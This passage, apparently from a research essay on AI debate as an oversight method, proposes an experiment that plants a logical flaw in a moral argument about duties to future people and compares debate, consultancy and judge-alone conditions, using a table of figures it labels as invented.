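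These replies work well for broken inferences and less well for premises. The raters' lasting disagreement about freedom arose where no step was clearly broken and the critique depended on an intuition. It is also uncertain whether removing bad arguments brings people closer to the right conclusion. Cooper and colleagues assume it does because people normally use arguments to reach philosophical conclusions, but this shows only that people trust the method, which Dai wouldn't deny.

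Some measures don't use the experts' opinions. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than "A" alone. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* tests whether a model can reconstruct well-known arguments for the main ethical theories. A model that fails either test is probably bad at philosophy, but one that passes both could still accept a false premise or repeat a famous argument without identifying its flaws.

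### Planting a flaw in a moral argument

An experiment could start with broken inferences, where the case for scoring is strongest. Earlier collections of answers with known errors mostly cover subjects such as programming, where the truth is uncontroversial. The design below uses answers with known errors in ethics. It is a new suggestion and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here.

The experimenters start with a moral argument whose steps follow, even if its premises are controversial:

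- People owe duties only to those with whom they can cooperate.
- Nobody alive today can cooperate with the residents of 2150.
- Therefore, nobody alive today owes duties to the residents of 2150.

They then make a second version by deleting the word "only". The conclusion no longer follows, because people might owe duties to others as well. Each judge sees one version and must say whether the conclusion follows and, if not, where the argument fails. The correct answer is the same however much the judge thinks future people matter.

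In the debate condition, Alice argues that the conclusion follows and Bob argues that it doesn't. Alice is right about the original argument, and Bob is right about the altered version. In the consultancy condition, the judge hears from only one of them, chosen at random. Because consultancy is a weak baseline, a third group of judges decides without hearing from either.

Alice might defend the altered version by saying that she obviously meant "only". Bob could then ask an earlier copy of her whether people owe anything to those who can't cooperate, such as newborn babies. If the copy says yes, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it says no, Alice is committed to a premise that many judges will reject. The experiment would also test whether cross-examination stops debaters from repairing a bad argument without admitting it.

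The experimenters should count false alarms as well as the flaws that judges find. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Find the planted flaw | Report a flaw in the original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Consultancy | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Debate that improves judgment | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| Debate that only makes judges suspicious | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

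Judges find flaws equally often in the last two rows, but in the last row they have mostly become readier to call any argument flawed. About 100 judges per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who find the flaw.

To study bias, the experimenters would ask each judge's opinion beforehand and plant flaws in arguments for both sides. Judges working alone might, for example, find 55% of the flaws in arguments whose conclusions they reject but only 25% in arguments whose conclusions they accept. If debate narrowed this gap without causing more false alarms, it would have made the judges fairer. The résumé and gambles experiments that Irving and Askell proposed are also meant to detect bias without an answer key, but the judges in them don't have to find a mistake in an argument.

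Before the experiment, experts with opposing moral views would check the original arguments for broken steps. Afterwards, they would rate the strength and centrality of any unexpected objections the judges raised, so that a judge who found a real flaw nobody had planted wouldn't be marked wrong. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that rating a single critique takes several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

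Researchers could also use the existing ratings without planting anything. They could ask people which of the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument is better, then ask again after two AI systems have debated the choice. If people often switched from the bad critique to the good one, debate would have helped them recognise a sound objection. Researchers would need many such pairs, ideally with both critiques rewritten in the same style and at the same length, because the long critiques that Cooper's team wrote are almost always strong.

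Neither design would test everything that matters. A missing "only" is easier to describe than a misleading intuition, and judges who notice the missing word may still accept or reject the premise about cooperation for bad reasons. The debaters should also be trained to win, because Alice may otherwise defend the altered argument badly.
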